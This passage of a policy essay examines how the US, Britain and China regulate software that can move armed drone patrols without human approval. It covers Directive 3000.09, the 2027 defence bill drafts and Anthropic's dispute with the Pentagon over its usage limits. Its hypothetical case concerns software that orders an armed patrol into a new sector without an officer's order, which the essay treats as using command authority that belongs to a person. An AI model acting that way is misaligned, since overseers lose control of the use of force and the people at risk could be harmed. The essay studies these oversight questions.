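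Other guidance covers how programmers build software. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that new procedures took effect on 8 September. Well-written code can still send a patrol to the wrong place if nobody has decided which moves it may order.

Directive 3000.09 also binds only the Department of Defense. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA, and that the United States had no government-wide policy for autonomous weapons in policing or border control. If a border agency bought the drones and software in the test case, the directive would not apply even to the version that selects its own targets.

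A small amendment to the directive would close much of the military gap. The Pentagon could apply the directive's rules on testing, controls and human judgment to any software that can order an armed platform into a new area without approval. It could reserve the senior review for weapons that select their own targets. A small change to a patrol program would then not need approval from three of the department's top officials.

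### A revision due in September 2026

The Pentagon had an opportunity to make such a change in 2026. On 5 June, President Trump ordered it to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. One stated aim was to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That wording suits allocation software well, since a program that moves a patrol without an order is using authority that normally belongs to an officer.

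The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version as of early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon must brief congressional committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so lawmakers may learn of a revision before the public does.

The order worried some Democrats in Congress, who feared that the administration would weaken safety procedures and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Their concern partly reflects the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Lawfare describes the strategy's goal as an "AI-first" fighting force. The directive could also benefit from an update for less contentious reasons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions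 Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

Congress has considered putting rules into law through the defence bill for 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the Senate committee's draft, which keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and makes it more specific. Systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

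Testing would depend on an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The draft would also have the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential military skills. The experience of Patriot crews suggests this is a sensible precaution.

The House committee's draft leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. The full House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

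Two separate U.S. Senate bills focus on weapons. Senator Mark Kelly's *S. 4682* (2026) would set requirements for human judgment, and Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* deals with design and safety. The Senate committee included large parts of Kelly's proposal in its draft.

None of these rules had become law by early December, when the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a draft. The committee versions also focus on weapons and the use of force, so they might not cover software that only repositions a patrol. If "near miss" were read broadly, the database could include cases where software sent armed drones to the wrong sector, which could help officials find a pattern before anyone was killed.

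The gap will matter more if the Pentagon carries out its plan for a US Autonomous Warfare Command, because a force with more drones has more reason to let software assign them. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is meant to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes and begin operating by October 2027.

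### Britain regulates the AI, China mostly the weapon

Britain's Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, including systems unrelated to weapons. Project teams must assess ethical risks and keep reviewing them while a system is in use. Each major defence organisation must have a senior officer for responsible AI, and the riskiest cases need approval at a higher level. The publication implements principles from 2022, which include human responsibility and an adequate understanding of how a system works.

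JSP 936 would therefore apply to the patrol software even if a crew approved every shot, provided that the software counted as AI. The British definition emphasises machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially if they learn from data. A fixed formula that sends the nearest patrol to the latest alarm might not qualify, although it could move the same armed drones to the same village. In the United States, the uncertainty is instead about whether the software is part of a weapon.

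A risk assessment also does not guarantee that a person will approve the move, since it could allow the software to switch patrols between two empty sectors on its own. Britain's policy is stricter about attacks, requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so member states cannot rely on that civilian law to limit them.

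China has published no comparably detailed rulebook for its own forces. Its clearest official text is a working paper it submitted in 2022 to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The paper divides these weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones and gives the unacceptable ones five characteristics:

- they are lethal
- no person intervenes or has control during the whole task
- nobody can stop them once they start
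- they strike without regard to conditions, scenarios or targets
- they learn by themselves and develop beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, almost no weapon qualifies, and a manufacturer could exempt one by adding a stop button. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with international humanitarian law. The paper is a diplomatic position and does not reveal what Chinese commanders may delegate, and their secret orders could be stricter.

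| Published policy | A crew approves each shot | The drones select their own targets |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No senior review; unclear whether the directive covers the software | May attack in Sector B only if the commander's intentions include it |
| Britain | Risk assessment if the software counts as AI | Also requires suitable human involvement in the attack |
| China | Not addressed | Acceptable if people keep control, can stop the drones and comply with IHL |

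None of the three policies clearly forbids the software from moving the patrol. A government that wants a person to approve such moves has to put that requirement in its orders for the operation or in the software's settings.

### Anthropic's two limits

A software supplier can also try to set limits. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, let the Pentagon use its models for military work except for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed these limits. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

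The company lost a $200 million contract, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). The government also designated it a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop working with it, and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it.

A strong democratic argument supports the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management. Commanders also need to know that a tool will still work halfway through a campaign. If each supplier set its own terms, the same staff might have to follow different rules in every program they used.

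Anthropic maintains that it can decide what its product is fit for. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. "Any lawful use" also offers less protection than it might seem to, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass the senior review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. A supplier that agrees to every lawful use also agrees in advance to uses that later revisions permit.

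The courts have so far disagreed about the government's response. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin found "unlawful retaliation" and no meaningful threat to national security from the company's products. Lin permanently blocked the measures before her, but Popular AI (2026) notes in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

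In late September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain label. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the ruling upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts. The Washington court was not reviewing Lin's judgment, because appeals from her court go to a different circuit. The two rulings conflict over the label, but neither requires the Pentagon to buy a model on the supplier's terms.

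A supplier's limits are therefore a fragile safeguard, because the Pentagon can buy another model and a company can drop its limits to win a contract. Anthropic's limits would probably not have covered the first version of the test case, because the drones would not be fully autonomous weapons if Claude chose the sector and a crew approved each shot. Limits meant to last need to be in legislation, where a new contract cannot remove them.

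### Do strict rules cost too much speed?

Hegseth's strategy is based on the argument that a force which waits for approval will lose to one that does not. In the test case, drones flying at 150 kilometres an hour need 10 minutes to reach Sector B. If the vehicles there will be under cover in 11 minutes and an officer takes two minutes to approve the move, the drones arrive a minute too late. An opponent whose software sent its drones immediately would reach the vehicles in time.

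Requiring approval at the time of a move causes delay, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it. A commander who has checked both sectors in the morning can let the software move a patrol between them, and the patrol arrives in 10 minutes. The senior review takes place before a weapon enters service, so it may delay a purchase but does not slow a crew in battle. The review can be waived if the purchase is urgent.

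Advance approval can become outdated, for example if refugees enter Sector B in the afternoon. An opponent that ignores this can move faster, but it risks attacking the wrong people or sending its drones after a decoy. The argument about less restrained opponents also assumes that how restrained they are is known. China's working paper does not reveal how quickly its forces can move a patrol or who has to approve the move.

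Supporters of clear limits reply that uncertainty also causes delays, especially among allies. Suppose the drones are American and a British brigade is responsible for Sector B. If the two headquarters have not agreed which moves software may order, a British officer may need 15 minutes to find out whether the patrol can enter. The vehicles would be gone long before the patrol arrived. With a shared list of approved moves, the patrol could leave at once. NATO members already give autonomous sensors different permissions to trigger weapons, so the problem would affect other allies too.

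There is some evidence of a similar problem in weapons development. Lawfare reports that the unclear wording of the original directive "cast a shadow" over new technologies with any degree of autonomy. This evidence applies to developers, who can wait months for a lawyer's answer, not to an allied headquarters with 11 minutes to act.

The allies' argument supports clear rules more than strict ones, because a clear rule letting software send armed drones anywhere would be just as quick. Allies would still have to persuade each other to accept it. The British brigade would have good reason to refuse if its own troops or nearby villagers bore the risk, and to agree if the list covered only empty sectors and expired at the end of each day.
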